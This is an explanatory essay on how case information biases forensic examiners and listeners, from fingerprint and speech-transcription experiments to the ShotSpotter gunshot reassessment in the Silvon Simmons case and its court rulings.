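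Their second experiment asked 53 students from the same course to choose drug tests for five other deaths. Students tended to order a screen for medicines when the dead person was old and tests for recreational drugs when the person was young. Age and ethnicity changed together (a car crash victim was an 18-year-old Black man in one version and a 74-year-old white man in another), so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The researchers wanted laboratories to follow a consistent set of tests and document any departure, because a laboratory that looks for a drug in only one group will come to believe that only that group uses it. They did not recommend hiding details such as age and ethnicity from the people choosing the tests.

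### What examiners find on a suspect's computer

In the experiments described so far, participants were given the evidence. Nina Sunde and Dror studied examiners who had to find it themselves in their 2021 paper *A hierarchy of expert performance (HEP) applied to digital forensics*. They gave 53 digital examiners from eight countries a copy of the files on an office computer and asked them to investigate a leak of confidential information. The examiners worked alone, and the researchers checked their reports for 11 pieces of evidence, such as emails and chats. Finding these took only basic skills, according to Bastian in *New Study Reveals Digital Forensic Examiners Inclined to Biasability*.

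Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias* describes a study in which a control group of digital forensic examiners received only the scenario. Other examiners also read that the suspect had confessed, that the suspect had sided with workers in a wage dispute, or information that pointed to innocence. Those who read about innocence found the fewest pieces of evidence, and those who read about the wage dispute found the most. Those who read about the confession found about as many as the control group.

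That last result is hard to explain if a stronger story simply produces a stronger bias. Perhaps people who hear of a confession see less need to keep searching, while those who hear a hint of a motive become curious. The result could also be due to chance, since each group had only about 13 people.

Examiners who had read the same story also often disagreed with one another. The most consistent group scored 0.51 for agreement on what its members found, on a scale where 0.80 is strong and anything below 0.667 is inadequate. Nobody found all 11 pieces, and about a quarter found four or fewer. Courts have difficulty detecting such omissions because a report seldom shows what the examiner overlooked.

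### Larger samples and a null result

In a later, larger study, *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, Dror, Wolf and colleagues gave 252 people involved in death investigations the same autopsy findings for four single gunshot wounds, but different accounts of the circumstances. The participants tended to rely more on the circumstances than on the autopsy. This is strong evidence that context affects these decisions, but less clearly evidence of bias, because the difference between suicide and homicide often lies in the circumstances, and the people who decide it are supposed to consider them.

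The most important contrary result comes from Pena, Stoiloff and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of cognitive bias, examiner expertise, and stimulus material*. They asked fingerprint experts and students to compare fingerprints and shoe prints, and varied how much case information each person received beforehand. Withholding all of the information had no effect on the answers, and neither did removing only the task-irrelevant parts. The experts did better than the students on fingerprints but no better on shoe prints.

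This result is evidence against the idea that any detail about a case will sway any examiner. It is compatible with the 2006 experiment, in which the Madrid story gave examiners the answer, unlike routine case information. It also weakens conclusions drawn from students, at least for tasks in which training makes a large difference. The result is less reassuring for people working outside their expertise, because the fingerprint experts had no advantage over the students when they examined footwear evidence.

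### When a story has the most influence

The best-supported condition for bias is ambiguous evidence, which leaves more room for expectations to influence a judgment. Before the 2006 study, Dror's group found that an emotional story made university students more likely to declare two fingerprints a match, but only when the prints were unclear. The toxicology students' answers also shifted most for the reading closest to the cut-off.

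Subjective criteria probably matter for a similar reason. The DNA analysts had guidelines, but these left enough to judgement that analysts in one laboratory reached three different conclusions. The toxicology students had a fixed rule for comparing one exact number with another. They still made mistakes, but on the clear readings more than 80% of them were right whatever they had read about the case.

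It is harder to tell whether stronger expectations have a greater effect. Among fingerprint examiners, the share of changed judgements was 80% with the Madrid story and 17% with confessions and alibis, and Pena and colleagues found no detectable effect from routine case information. However, these studies differ in too many other ways to be ranked by strength of expectation, and the confession that had no effect on digital examiners does not fit the pattern.

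Many reformers also think that examiners are more vulnerable to bias when they hear about the case before recording a judgement. This is plausible, since an examiner with a written answer has to notice and explain any change. None of the four main experiments tested it. The fingerprint examiners had an earlier answer on file, but they did not know that it concerned the prints in front of them, so they could not know that they had a change to explain. Direct evidence has to come from tests of remedies.

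### Objections to the research

*Forensic science's identity crisis* (Spinney, 2025) describes a field divided over when context becomes bias. Psychologists writing in The Open University's *CSI* point out that some studies of contextual bias had very small samples, some lacked a control group and others did not measure accuracy. They agree that context may influence examiners but think it is too early to remove it from forensic work. The experiments above have the same faults. The fingerprint study had five examiners, the DNA study had no second group of analysts for comparison, and the drug-testing study did not measure whether analysts chose the right tests.

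It is also fair to criticise the use of students, a limitation Hamnett and Dror acknowledge. They reply that entry-level technicians with only a degree often carry out the screening test, so final-year students are not very different from the people who do the work. This is a reasonable defence for a colour-change test with a cut-off, but it would be a poor one for fingerprints.

Artificial tasks could distort the results in either direction. People who know they are in an experiment may not believe the story, or may guess the experiment's purpose and behave accordingly. Dror and Hampikian argue that an invented story has less effect than one the examiner believes. If so, laboratory studies underestimate the problem. But researchers designed the Madrid story to mislead, whereas much of what police tell a laboratory is true. The kind of information involved is realistic enough. According to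 *Biased and Biasing*, more than 40% of formal requests for a forensic examination disclose whether the suspect has a criminal record.

A deeper objection is that context can change an expert's answer without making it wrong. The Open University argues that knowing about a confession could make decisions more accurate, and cites a rape and murder case in which detectives told a laboratory to look only for semen. The examiners missed blood that turned out to be crucial. The example supports giving somebody at the laboratory enough information to choose the right tests. It gives weaker support for providing context in general, because the detectives' instruction was itself information from the investigation, and it narrowed the search.

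The objection is weak for the 2006 experiment, because two independent examiners had confirmed the matches that four people then abandoned. It is harder to dismiss elsewhere. Hamnett and Dror accept that a biased process can reach the right result, and call this the right decision for the wrong reasons. They add that some case information is inadmissible in court, so an examiner who relies on it may bring in material that the jury isn't allowed to hear. On this view, an experiment has found a problem if examiners' answers change with what they are told about the case, even if it doesn't show how many of the answers were wrong.

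### What examiners believe about themselves

In *Cognitive Bias and Blindness*, Kukucka, Kassin and colleagues (2017) surveyed 403 experienced forensic examiners in 21 countries. About 71% saw bias as a concern for forensic science as a whole and 52% for their own discipline, but only 26% thought it affected their own judgements. Most regarded those judgements as nearly infallible, and fewer than half had received any training on bias.

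An individual examiner who gives that set of answers could be right, because some disciplines rely more on judgement than others and some people are harder to sway, such as the one fingerprint examiner who did not change his or her mind. But examiners cannot all be less susceptible to bias than average, and they have no reliable way of telling by introspection which of them are.

Many of those surveyed also believed they could reduce bias through willpower. The 2006 experiment tested that belief directly, though with only five examiners. All of them had been told to ignore the story, but four still changed their answers.

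### How closely gunshot review resembles these experiments

Gunshot recordings are only sometimes ambiguous. A loud burst that many sensors picked up is like a clear fingerprint, and these experiments give little reason to expect a police account to change how an analyst labels it. The risk is greater with faint or echoing sounds. Police are also most likely to ask about these sounds again, because the system may have missed or dismissed them.

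The criteria for calling a sound a gunshot are also subjective, at least in the 2021 operations document, which relies on how the waveform looks and how certain the reviewer is. Locating the sound leaves less room for judgement. The analyst uses judgement to choose the pulses, but a formula then calculates the position from them, much as the cut-off gave the toxicology students their answer.

A real-time reviewer normally has no police account, so most of this research applies to that work only indirectly. But a forensic analyst who receives a request to reassess a missed gunshot, with "ground truth" attached, knows what answer the police expect. Such a request is closer to the Madrid story than to a routine case summary. An analyst who searches stored audio for a shot is in much the same position as the digital examiners, whose expectations appeared to affect how much they found.

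However, the Madrid story pushed experts to withdraw a positive finding, whereas a police request usually pushes them towards making one. The evidence for pressure towards a positive finding is more limited, and comes mainly from the uncontrolled DNA comparison, the digital examiners who read about the wage dispute, and research on students.

Gunshot review has an advantage that the fingerprint examiners lacked, because when the system raises an alert, its label, shot count and coordinates normally exist before police have given their account. A later reader can therefore see what changed. But that record comes from the software and the real-time reviewer, and it does not show what the forensic analyst would have concluded without the police account. When the system raised no alert, there may be no earlier judgement to compare. All four of the main experiments used visual evidence, whereas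 a gunshot analyst has to listen as well.

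## How expectation changes what listeners hear

The evidence closest to gunshot review comes from experiments on unclear recordings of speech. Police sometimes record suspects secretly, and the recordings can be so unclear that Australian courts let a detective supply a transcript to help the jury. Helen Fraser, a phonetician at the University of Melbourne, has tested whether such transcripts help people hear what a speaker said or lead them to hear something else.

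### Suggesting a phrase

One of her recordings is a 1994 emergency call from New Zealand, in which David Bain reported that he had found his parents and siblings murdered. A jury convicted him of the murders. While digitising the call for his 2009 retrial, a police officer thought he heard "I shot the prick" in four seconds of heavy breathing. Phonetics experts on both sides agreed that the officer had misheard, but disagreed about what Bain had said, if anything. The second jury did not hear those four seconds, and acquitted him.

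Fraser and Kinoshita (2021), in *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming*, played part of the call to 50 students, most of them from a forensic linguistics course. On first hearing, with no hints, nobody heard the officer's phrase, "I shot the prick". Nineteen heard no words at all, and about a third heard "I can't breathe", which some of the experts had tentatively proposed. The researchers then told half the students that some people think they hear the officer's phrase, and asked whether the speaker might have said it. About half said yes, nearly all with some confidence. The other 25 were first given "I can't breathe", and 21 accepted it. When they were then given the officer's phrase, about half accepted that too.

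Listeners can easily say yes to that question, since they can agree that someone "might have said" a phrase without hearing it clearly. An earlier experiment, reported in Fraser (2018), *‘Assisting’ listeners to hear words that aren’t there*, was more demanding. It used a secret recording from an Australian murder trial. The detective's transcript included the words "at the start we made a pact", which helped to convict the speaker. Fraser later analysed the recording and concluded that the transcript was wrong.

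She asked 76 native English speakers to transcribe a minute of the recording without help. She then asked 39 of them to listen for the detective's phrase and 37 to listen for "Adelaide bank account", which she had made up because some syllables elsewhere in the recording vaguely resembled it. Both groups could then transcribe the recording again. The table shows how many listeners found each phrase in the part of the recording where it was supposed to be.

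| Response | "Adelaide bank account" (invented) | "At the start we made a pact" (detective's) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the full phrase before the suggestion | 1 of 76 | 0 of 76 |
| Definitely heard it after the suggestion | 25 of 37 | 6 of 39 |
| Thought they heard it after the suggestion | 12 of 37 | 5 of 39 |
| Wrote the full phrase in a second transcript | 24 of 30 | 7 of 31 |

Everyone who listened for the invented phrase heard it, but most people who listened for the detective's phrase did not. Fraser attributes the difference to the sound, which fits the rhythm of the invented phrase better. A suggestion therefore has more influence when the recording contains something that roughly matches it. For a gunshot analyst, that could be an echo at about the time police expect a fifth shot.

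The suggestion also affected what people heard in another part of the recording, where 3% of listeners wrote the word "bank" before any suggestion, compared with 37% of those who had been listening for the Adelaide phrase. Some commented that they could hear more now that they knew the subject. Fraser does not know what the speaker said in the Adelaide passage, and she warns that agreement among listeners does not prove they are right. Two gunshot analysts who have read the same police account could likewise agree because of that account rather than the sound itself.

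### Knowing about the case

Police may tell an analyst about an incident without saying exactly what to listen for. Fraser, in *Forensic Transcription*, describes an experiment that added a story to the murder-trial recording. Without any background, the detective's phrase had only a weak effect on listeners, but a majority accepted it after hearing a story similar to the real case. Many then relied on the phrase to judge the speaker's guilt, so it seemed to confirm the story that had made it believable.

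In *Confirmation Bias for Degraded Forensic Audio Evidence* (2022), psychologist Megan Giroux separated the effects of a general story from those of a specific suggestion. She recorded harmless sentences that could sound criminal if a listener misheard one word, such as "there was mud everywhere", which could be heard as "there was blood everywhere", and then distorted the recordings. In her first study, 417 people transcribed 48 sentences. Those who knew nothing about the speakers gave incriminating versions 23% of the time, compared with 31% for people who believed they were hearing criminal suspects on a wiretap and 28% for those who also read that eyewitnesses had identified the accused. The extra evidence of guilt therefore did not add to the bias.

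Her second study varied the quality of the recordings and gave some participants a transcript containing the incriminating errors. The table shows how often each group misheard the sentences as incriminating.

| Recording | No context | Told the speakers were suspects | Given an incriminating transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 5% | 12% | 22% |
| Slightly degraded | 19% | 29% | 44% |
| Moderately degraded | 15% | 27% | 57% |

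The general story added 7 to 12 percentage points, while the transcript added 17 points for clear recordings and 42 for the worst ones. If the same is true of gunshots, telling an analyst "we think there were five shots" would be riskier than saying "there was a shooting", especially when the recording is faint. The transcript influenced listeners even when the recording was clear, though some may have simply trusted it over their ears.

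These percentages do not show how often people would mishear an ordinary wiretap. Giroux designed the sentences to be easy to mishear, and for the first study she chose versions that had drawn more than twice as many incriminating errors in a pilot when listeners were given the suspect story. The percentages also do not show whether people heard the wrong word or guessed it, because "blood" is a reasonable guess if the speaker is a suspect and the sound is unclear.

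Giroux proposes that context makes a sound easier to process, and that listeners mistake this ease for clarity in the recording. People with transcripts responded faster to the degraded recordings, which supports her view, but having a phrase ready may also have helped them type faster. People who knew only that the speakers were suspects made more errors without responding detectably faster, so ease of processing cannot be the whole explanation.

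### Why it is hard to hear the sound afresh

Listeners use context to fill gaps in a sound, usually without noticing. In a classic experiment that Giroux describes, people heard a word with its first sound missing, leaving only "eel". They tended to hear "wheel" in a sentence about an axle and "peel" in one about an orange. The missing sound seemed to be there, so they didn't realize they had guessed and had no reason to doubt what they had heard.

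A suggestion can affect what listeners hear even when they know it is wrong. Fraser describes a comedian who tells his audience to expect the lyric "just let me staple the vicar", then plays "just let me state for the record". They hear the silly version although they know it cannot be right. She also describes a 2011 experiment in which 190 people listened to the Bain call. None heard "I shot the prick" at first, but about a third did after it was suggested. About half of those still heard it after learning that experts on both sides had rejected it.

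A rival suggestion can be more effective than a correction. Among the students in Fraser and Kinoshita's study, all but one of those who first accepted the officer's phrase changed their minds when "I can't breathe" was suggested next. Going back to hearing no words was less common, and the number who heard none fell from 19 to seven after one suggestion and was six after both. An analyst who expects five shots might similarly switch to four if someone suggests that one of the sounds was an echo, but both counts would still have come from other people.

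The students who heard the officer's phrase first also accepted "I can't breathe" less often afterwards (17 of 25, compared with 21 of 25 among those who heard "I can't breathe" first). The researchers suggest that the wrong phrase had distracted them, but a difference at least this large would arise by chance about a third of the time.

Warnings may help for a while. Giroux tested the instructions that Canadian judges give juries about recordings and transcripts. The instructions reduced incriminating errors when people interpreted the recordings right after reading a false transcript, but made no difference after a week.

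Knowing the supposed answer also makes it harder to judge how clear a recording is. Giroux, Connolly and colleagues found in *Cognitive Biases in Interpreting and Evaluating Degraded Audio Recordings* (2018) that people overestimated how well others could identify degraded words. An analyst who has been told about a fifth shot may therefore sincerely assure a court that anyone could hear it.

Cleaning up a recording does not necessarily stop expectation from changing what listeners hear. The University of Melbourne's *Research Report* describes a documentary whose makers said that "enhancing" an unintelligible recording had revealed four incriminating phrases. Without hints, Fraser's listeners heard none of the phrases in either the original or the enhanced version, but some heard those exact phrases once she suggested them.

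### Comparing listeners with a voice-recognition system

Listeners can also do badly when nobody has told them what to expect. In *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts*, Basu, Bali and colleagues (2022) played 61 pairs of voice recordings to 169 listeners. The pairs imitated the conditions of a real case, with one recording resembling a noisy phone call and the other an interview in an echoing room. The listeners and an automatic speaker-recognition system each gave likelihood ratios expressing how strongly each pair pointed to one speaker rather than two.

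The researchers scored these ratios with a measure called *C*llr, in which lower is better:

*C*llr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) for same-speaker pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) for different-speaker pairs].

LR is the likelihood ratio in favour of the recordings having the same speaker. Someone who always answered 1, meaning that the recordings favoured neither possibility, would score 1. The score penalises confident mistakes heavily. A ratio of 100 adds only 0.01 to the total used for the relevant average if the speaker is the same, but 6.7 if not.

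The system scored 0.42 and the best listener 0.51, where lower is better. Of the 169 listeners, 104 scored 1 or worse, so their answers were no more useful than always giving a likelihood ratio of 1. Unfamiliarity with likelihood ratios could explain some of the listeners' poor scores, but not all, because every listener also classified fewer pairs correctly than the system, which got 87% right. Listeners' estimates of their own accuracy were a poor guide to how well they did.

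A separate group of 57 people saw the system's answer for each pair before giving their own. They did better than unaided listeners, but none had a better *C*llr than the system alone, and only one classified more pairs correctly. This suggests that hiding ShotSpotter's confidence rating from reviewers could make them less accurate if the software were as good as this voice system.

The study cannot show whether that is true of ShotSpotter. Its listeners compared voices and had no special training, whereas gunshot reviewers train to classify short bangs. Basu and colleagues also cite older research in which forensic voice specialists matched or beat automatic systems. The voice system had passed tests under the same recording conditions, but those tests do not measure the accuracy of a gunshot classifier. Geoffrey Morrison, one of the researchers, told the Associated Press that he did not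 know whether a ShotSpotter reviewer and the software together would outperform the software alone. He said the company should run tests to demonstrate that they do.

The study also did not test contextual bias, since the listeners had no case information. More than 90% of them still favoured "different speakers" more than the system did, perhaps because the two recording conditions made the voices sound less alike. A tendency to favour one answer therefore does not by itself show that case information caused it.

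### What makes a recorded gunshot ambiguous

Close to a gun, the muzzle blast can exceed 150 decibels, according to Maher (2016). The blast is also directional, so the same shot can sound different depending on where the gun points. In open air, the level falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. A blast of 150 decibels at one metre would be about 96 decibels at 500 metres, before any weakening by buildings. Air also absorbs high frequencies more than low ones, which makes a distant shot sound less sharp.

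A sharp crack may arrive as a dull thump after bending around buildings or bouncing off them. According to Maher's *Acoustical Characterization of Gunshots*, these effects and background noise may limit what an analyst can learn from a recording.

Echoes can also resemble extra shots. In SoundThinking's sample report, nine shots in 3.3 seconds are about 0.41 seconds apart on average. An echo that travels 140 metres further than the direct sound arrives 0.41 seconds after it, when a listener following the rhythm would expect another shot. A building 70 metres behind the gun, on the side away from the microphone, could cause that delay.

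Investigators commonly ask audio experts who fired first, as Maher notes, but when gunfire overlaps, the order of sounds on one recording may not be the order of the shots. If one person fires 50 milliseconds before another who is 30 metres closer to the microphone, the second shot reaches it first, because sound takes 88 milliseconds to travel the extra 30 metres. A loud blast can also hide quieter sounds.

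Bangs that differ may still come from the same gun. According to the National Institute of Justice, Maher fired the same gun ten times and found appreciable differences between shots, including in the length of the muzzle blast. An analyst who expects two shooters could mistake this ordinary variation for a second weapon.

Fireworks are hard to distinguish from gunshots because both are explosions with a sudden start and a quick decay. Distance and echoes can remove the finer details that might tell them apart. Rhythm may help, but people do not always fire at regular intervals, and someone can set off firecrackers one at a time. Maher told the Associated Press that a listener can convince himself he is hearing a gunshot, and this is most plausible under these conditions.

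### How several sensors limit the listener

SoundThinking's analysts have more information than Fraser's listeners did. They can see the waveform and compare arrival times at several sensors, which gives them a way to tell a second shot from an echo.

If someone fires twice from the same spot, at times *t*₁ and *t*₂, a sensor at distance *d* receives the shots at *t*₁ + *d*/*c* and *t*₂ + *d*/*c*, where *c* is the speed of sound. The gap between them is *t*₂ − *t*₁ at every sensor. An echo follows the direct sound by (*r* − *d*)/*c*, where *r* is the length of the reflected path, and this gap usually differs between sensors.

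For example, if a long wall stands 35 metres east of the gun, a sensor 200 metres to the west picks up the echo about 206 milliseconds after it picks up the shot, but for a sensor 200 metres to the north the gap is only 35 milliseconds. A real second shot from the same spot would produce the same gap at both sensors. Even if the shooter ran at five metres a second for 0.4 seconds between shots, the gap would change by no more than about 6 milliseconds. If several sensors recorded both sounds clearly, an analyst who made this comparison would have a good reason to reject a mistaken police count.

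The check is weakest for faint shots that only one or two sensors picked up. The timings can narrow down how many bangs there were much more than what caused them. They do little to tell guns from fireworks, because two firecrackers set off in the same place also produce equal gaps.

The analyst also has to decide which pulses to compare. In a noisy recording, someone looking for a fifth shot may find a bump at roughly the right time on each sensor and treat the bumps as the same sound. Fraser warns that acoustic analysis of speech is open to unconscious bias unless the analyst's exposure to suggestions is controlled. Seeing the evidence does not by itself prevent bias, since the fingerprint examiners who changed their answers could see the prints.

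### How far the speech evidence applies to gunshots

None of the listening experiments described here used gunshots or tested trained gunshot reviewers with and without a police account. They support the idea that expectation could change how an analyst hears a faint bang, but they cannot show how often this happens or how many shots it would add to the analyst's count.

Evidence from speech may overstate how much expectation affects gunshot analysis. People know thousands of words and are used to filling in missing sounds, which helps them hear a suggested phrase. A gunshot has no grammar or meaning to help them in this way. But a police count may need to change an analyst's judgment only slightly. An analyst who hasn't seen the police account might already be unsure whether a recording contains four shots or five, whereas nobody heard "I shot the prick" before it was suggested.

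Training may offer some protection against suggestion. The experts in the Bain case rejected a phrase that about half of the linguistics students accepted, but they could not agree on an alternative. Gunshot reviewers may likewise be better than untrained listeners at rejecting an implausible suggestion, but they have less protection against a plausible one, such as that an echo in the recording is an extra shot.

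## When police ask an analyst to listen again for more shots

In April 2016 a police officer in Rochester, New York, shot Silvon Simmons and said that Simmons had fired first. ShotSpotter's software had classed the sounds as a helicopter. After police contacted the company, its staff relabelled them as gunshots, raised the count from three to four, and then found a fifth, earlier sound that fitted the officer's account. The experiments on unclear speech suggest that a request to listen for more shots could affect what an analyst hears. The Simmons case is documented in unusual detail because it led to two trials and a series of rulings, the last in 2025.

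### The shooting on Immel Street

Shortly before 9 p.m. on 1 April, Simmons left his home on Immel Street in a neighbour's grey Chevrolet Impala to go to a nearby shop. Officer Joseph Ferrigno was interested in a suspect who drove a similar car. When the Impala returned, Ferrigno pulled up at the driveway and shone a spotlight on it. Simmons ran towards his backyard, and Ferrigno fired four shots, three of which hit him. Ferrigno said that before he fired, he saw Simmons reach back, then saw a muzzle flash and heard a shot. Simmons said that he had no gun and that he ran because someone he could not identify was pointing one at him.

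Everyone agreed that Ferrigno fired four shots, so the dispute was over whether there had been a fifth. The other evidence was mixed. Police found a Ruger handgun a few feet from where Simmons fell, but the DNA on it was not his. Two civilian witnesses heard only four shots. Jurors in the later civil trial heard evidence of a spent nine-millimetre casing in the Ruger's chamber, although earlier witnesses had disagreed about whether one was there.

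### What each person knew

The fullest account of the company's work is in *Simmons v. Ferrigno* (2023), in which Judge Frank Geraci of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of New York decided which parts of Simmons's civil suit could go to a jury. The table follows his account of the night and the week after.

| Time | Decision | Information available by then |
|---|---|---|
| 9:09 p.m., 1 April 2016 | The software logs three sounds as "Helicopter" and sends no alert | No police account |
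| Shortly before 1 a.m., 2 April | Robert Bresler, a company employee, changes the label to "Multiple Gunshots", "per customer", and the count to four | Mark Wiater, a police sergeant, had asked for "additional shots" |
| The same night | Bresler finds a fifth sound in a longer clip, about two seconds before the other four | The same request; Bresler says he knew neither the number of shots nor who had fired |
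| 6:52 a.m., 2 April | Ralph Clark, the chief executive, approves the release of the longer clip | Bresler's email with the recording of five sounds |
| 8 April | Paul Greene completes a Detailed Forensic Report listing five gunshots | The police request and Bresler's note of a fifth shot |

The first correction was right. Both sides in the civil case accepted that the system had recorded Ferrigno's four shots, so the software had mislabelled all four and counted only three. A setting called "squelch mode" had also suppressed the alert, so apparently no real-time reviewer heard the sounds that evening. Without a call from police, the company would probably have left them labelled as a helicopter.

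The basis for the new label is less clear. Bresler listened to the audio, but he also recorded that he had made the change "per customer". Someone reading the log cannot tell whether he would have heard gunshots if the customer had not already told him about a shooting.

The fifth sound is harder to assess. Bresler said he did not know who had fired or in what order, which counts in his favour. The sound he found came where Ferrigno's account required it, and that carries some weight because Wiater's request for additional shots would have covered a bang after the other four as well as one before them. But the word "additional" still made five a more welcome answer than four. Police also supplied details that were not task-relevant. Wiater wanted a reply within the hour and, according to Simmons, mentioned that an officer was involved. Another officer, Robert Wetzel, had emailed the company's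 support desk on 1 April about possible further requests over an "officer-involved shooting".

Bresler asked Wiater, "How many shots at this location?" Wiater did not answer. They were discussing several incidents, so the question may not have been about Immel Street. Geraci reasoned that Wiater's silence counted against a conspiracy, because a sergeant who wanted the company to invent a fifth shot would have had good reason to answer. That argument is persuasive, but the question also suggests that an employee about to count shots considered it normal to ask for the police count.

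Clark's approval was a privacy check, not a second opinion on the count. He reviewed longer clips to make sure they contained no incidental sounds besides gunfire. Bresler had already put the fifth shot in the incident notes, so Greene's report was not a fresh count either.

The witnesses also differed about who found the fifth sound. Bresler said he heard it in the longer clip on the first night. Greene testified at the criminal trial that police had asked him to search for additional shots, and that the count changed to five "only after my analysis". Prosecutors told Rochester's Democrat and Chronicle (*Is shot spotter reliable enough?*, 2017) that analysts found the sound after the prosecution asked them to review the audio again. Geraci mostly reconciled these accounts by accepting that Bresler heard the sound and Greene later changed the formal description, and he considered the remaining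 discrepancy minor. It matters more for bias than it did for his ruling, because the analysts could have known different things at different times. On the first night, Bresler may have known little beyond the request. By 8 April, prosecutors had charged Simmons with attempted aggravated murder, and anyone who looked for a fifth shot then could have known exactly what it would prove.

### Whether police supplied a number

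Geraci's ruling is clear that Wiater did not tell the company how many shots he thought there had been, but Wetzel may have. The best available source is Techdirt's *Man Shot By Cops Claims Shotspotter Found Phantom 'Gunshot'*, which quotes a summary of the criminal trial by Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy. According to Rosenberg, Wetzel testified that he left the scene after midnight, went to his office and opened a chat session with ShotSpotter, in which he gave the location, the time, "the number of possible shots" and the calibre of the weapons. Rosenberg adds that Wetzel said the company told him it had found a fifth gunshot at his request.

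This is a campaigner's paraphrase of testimony, not a transcript, and the article is unreliable on other points. Its author writes that Simmons was acquitted on all charges, but the jury convicted him of one. The author also places the Ruger several houses away, but according to the court record it was a few feet from him. The detail about the chat session is specific enough to take seriously, but too poorly sourced to rely on.

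The two accounts can both be true. Wiater may have given Bresler no number while Wetzel gave one to somebody else at the company. The accounts would conflict only if Wetzel's message reached Bresler before he listened, because Bresler said he did not know the number from any source. That could have happened, since Wetzel's chat began after midnight and Bresler changed the label shortly before 1 a.m. A complete chat log with names and times would settle the question.

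What police tell the analyst affects how strong a bias to expect. In Giroux's experiments, giving listeners a false transcript misled them much more than telling them that the speakers were suspects. Wiater's request resembles telling listeners about suspects, though the word "additional" also hints at what the analyst might hear, as the transcript did. A message giving the number of shots would be much closer to the transcript.

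### The criminal trial

Simmons's lawyers tried to keep the ShotSpotter evidence out of his trial in October 2017, arguing that the changing count showed the company was questionably close to the police. The Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, filed a brief that explicitly raised cognitive bias. The judge admitted the evidence, and Greene told the jury that the sounds were five gunshots.

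The jury acquitted Simmons of attempted murder and two other charges but convicted him of possessing a loaded gun. The Democrat and Chronicle's *Judge tosses conviction of man accused of shooting at cop* (2018) reports that the jurors went back to the recording several times during four days of deliberation. Some later described the conviction as a compromise to spare Simmons a worse outcome, according to a Reuters report summarised by the AI Incident Database. The verdict is therefore poor evidence of how many shots the jurors thought they heard.

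In February 2018 Judge Christopher Ciaccio threw out the conviction. He accepted that ShotSpotter evidence might be reliable enough alongside other proof, but said, "This case did not have buttressing evidence." The acquittals suggested to him that the jury had rejected the officers' version of events, so the conviction depended on the recording. He also thought the company had made a subjective judgement in raising its count from three shots to four and then five, which cast doubt on the evidence's reliability. His ruling rested partly on procedure, because Greene had given expert opinion without a pre-trial hearing on whether the method was sound, and the defence had not received records it needed to cross-examine him. Prosecutors then conceded that they could not prove possession without the ShotSpotter evidence, and the court dismissed the indictment.

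### Why clearing the company of fabrication leaves bias open

Simmons had already sued the city, several officers, the company and Greene, alleging that they had conspired to fabricate a gunshot. In September 2023 Geraci dismissed every claim against the company and Greene but let several claims against the officers, including excessive force, go to trial.

The claims against the company failed because they required deliberate falsehood. Simmons needed evidence from which a reasonable jury could infer that someone had altered the recording or had knowingly called an innocent noise a gunshot, and Geraci found none. He wrote that even on the reading most favourable to Simmons, the evidence showed only that the company "was mistaken" in identifying the first sound as a gunshot. He was not ruling that the company had made a mistake, because at this stage of a civil case he had to assume Simmons's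 version wherever the evidence allowed.

An analyst influenced by a police request makes that kind of honest mistake. Nobody in the lawsuit had a reason to ask why the analyst might have been mistaken, because any explanation other than intent led to the same result. Even if Geraci had been certain that Wiater's wording made Bresler hear a door slam as a pistol shot, the company would still have won.

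The evidence that cleared the company also had little bearing on bias. Bresler, Clark and Greene denied altering the audio, and Geraci saw no reason to disbelieve them. The two sides argued about MD5 hashes, codes computed from a file's contents that change if anyone edits the file. Simmons pointed out that the system creates them only when someone downloads a clip, so the original recording had none. Geraci replied that this showed at most that tampering was possible. But an unaltered recording of a car backfiring would pass every test of this kind, even if the analyst had labeled it gunfire.

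ShotSpotter has publicly treated fraud and bias as the same question. In July 2021 the news outlet VICE reported that police were telling ShotSpotter to alter evidence. ShotSpotter (2021) denied having fabricated evidence or altered audio in the Simmons case, and it later sued VICE for defamation. In that complaint it argued that each layer of its review stays on file, so the original record is never "modified", and that it would make no sense for such a company to frame innocent people. These are good answers to a charge of fraud, which is what VICE's editor had alleged on Twitter. But keeping the old label on file shows only that the judgement changed, and an analyst can be biased without having a motive. The complaint also quotes an email in which the company told VICE that its forensic reports were "100% accurate", which would rule out even honest error.

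### The 2024 trial and the 2025 appeal

Geraci set the rules for the civil trial in *Simmons v. Ferrigno* (2024), in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of New York. He admitted the recording because an earlier gunshot would support the officers' claim that they heard one before Ferrigno fired. He allowed Greene to describe how he made his report but not to give an expert opinion, because the defendants had not named him as an expert. He also excluded a report by the acoustics specialist Robert Maher, whom the company had hired as its expert earlier in the case. Neither side had listed Maher as a witness.

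The trial lasted from 9 to 25 April 2024, and the jury found for the officers and the city on every remaining claim. This conflicts less with the criminal verdict than it seems to, because in 2017 prosecutors had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that Simmons fired, whereas in 2024 Simmons had to prove his own case. Jurors who were unsure about the first sound could have reached both verdicts.

Simmons appealed, arguing in part that the court should have excluded all the ShotSpotter evidence. In June 2025, three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit rejected this argument in *Simmons v. Ferrigno* (2025), a summary order that sets no precedent. They upheld the admission of the recordings, Greene's factual testimony and his report. The trial judge had excluded any expert opinion on whether the sounds were gunshots, so the judges had no such opinion to review.

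The legal standards were low. An appeal court overturns a decision to admit evidence only if the decision was "arbitrary and irrational". Evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make a disputed fact more or less probable, so any likelihood ratio other than 1 is enough, even 1.1. The judges also found that Greene's testimony about the files' metadata was enough to show that nobody had tampered with them. They left the jury to weigh the system's accuracy, including its first report of three sounds, which it had called a helicopter.

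Simmons had compared the recordings to blurry photographs that could mean different things to different people. The judges answered that this was why a jury should hear them. Letting the jury decide is conventional, but it is less reassuring as a way to identify a faint bang, because the jurors already knew that one side needed five gunshots. Fraser's listeners heard suggested phrases in recordings where almost nobody had heard them unprompted.

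The jury heard the company's label for the sounds, because Greene sometimes said "shots" instead of "impulses" and his report called them gunshots. Simmons's lawyer never objected or asked the court to redact the word, and used it himself to attack Greene's credibility, so the appeal judges held that Simmons could not complain about it afterwards. They also said Ciaccio's 2018 ruling did not help Simmons, because it did not bind a federal court and dealt largely with problems absent from the civil trial, such as Greene's expert opinion.

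In Clark and Dooher's *Court to ShotSpotter Critics*, the company's chief executive and the head of its forensic team call the order "sharp, unambiguous" and present it as vindicating the technology. The order was a clear win on admissibility, because the judges decided that a jury could hear the recording. But they made no finding that the first sound was a gunshot or that the company's analysts can tell whether it was.

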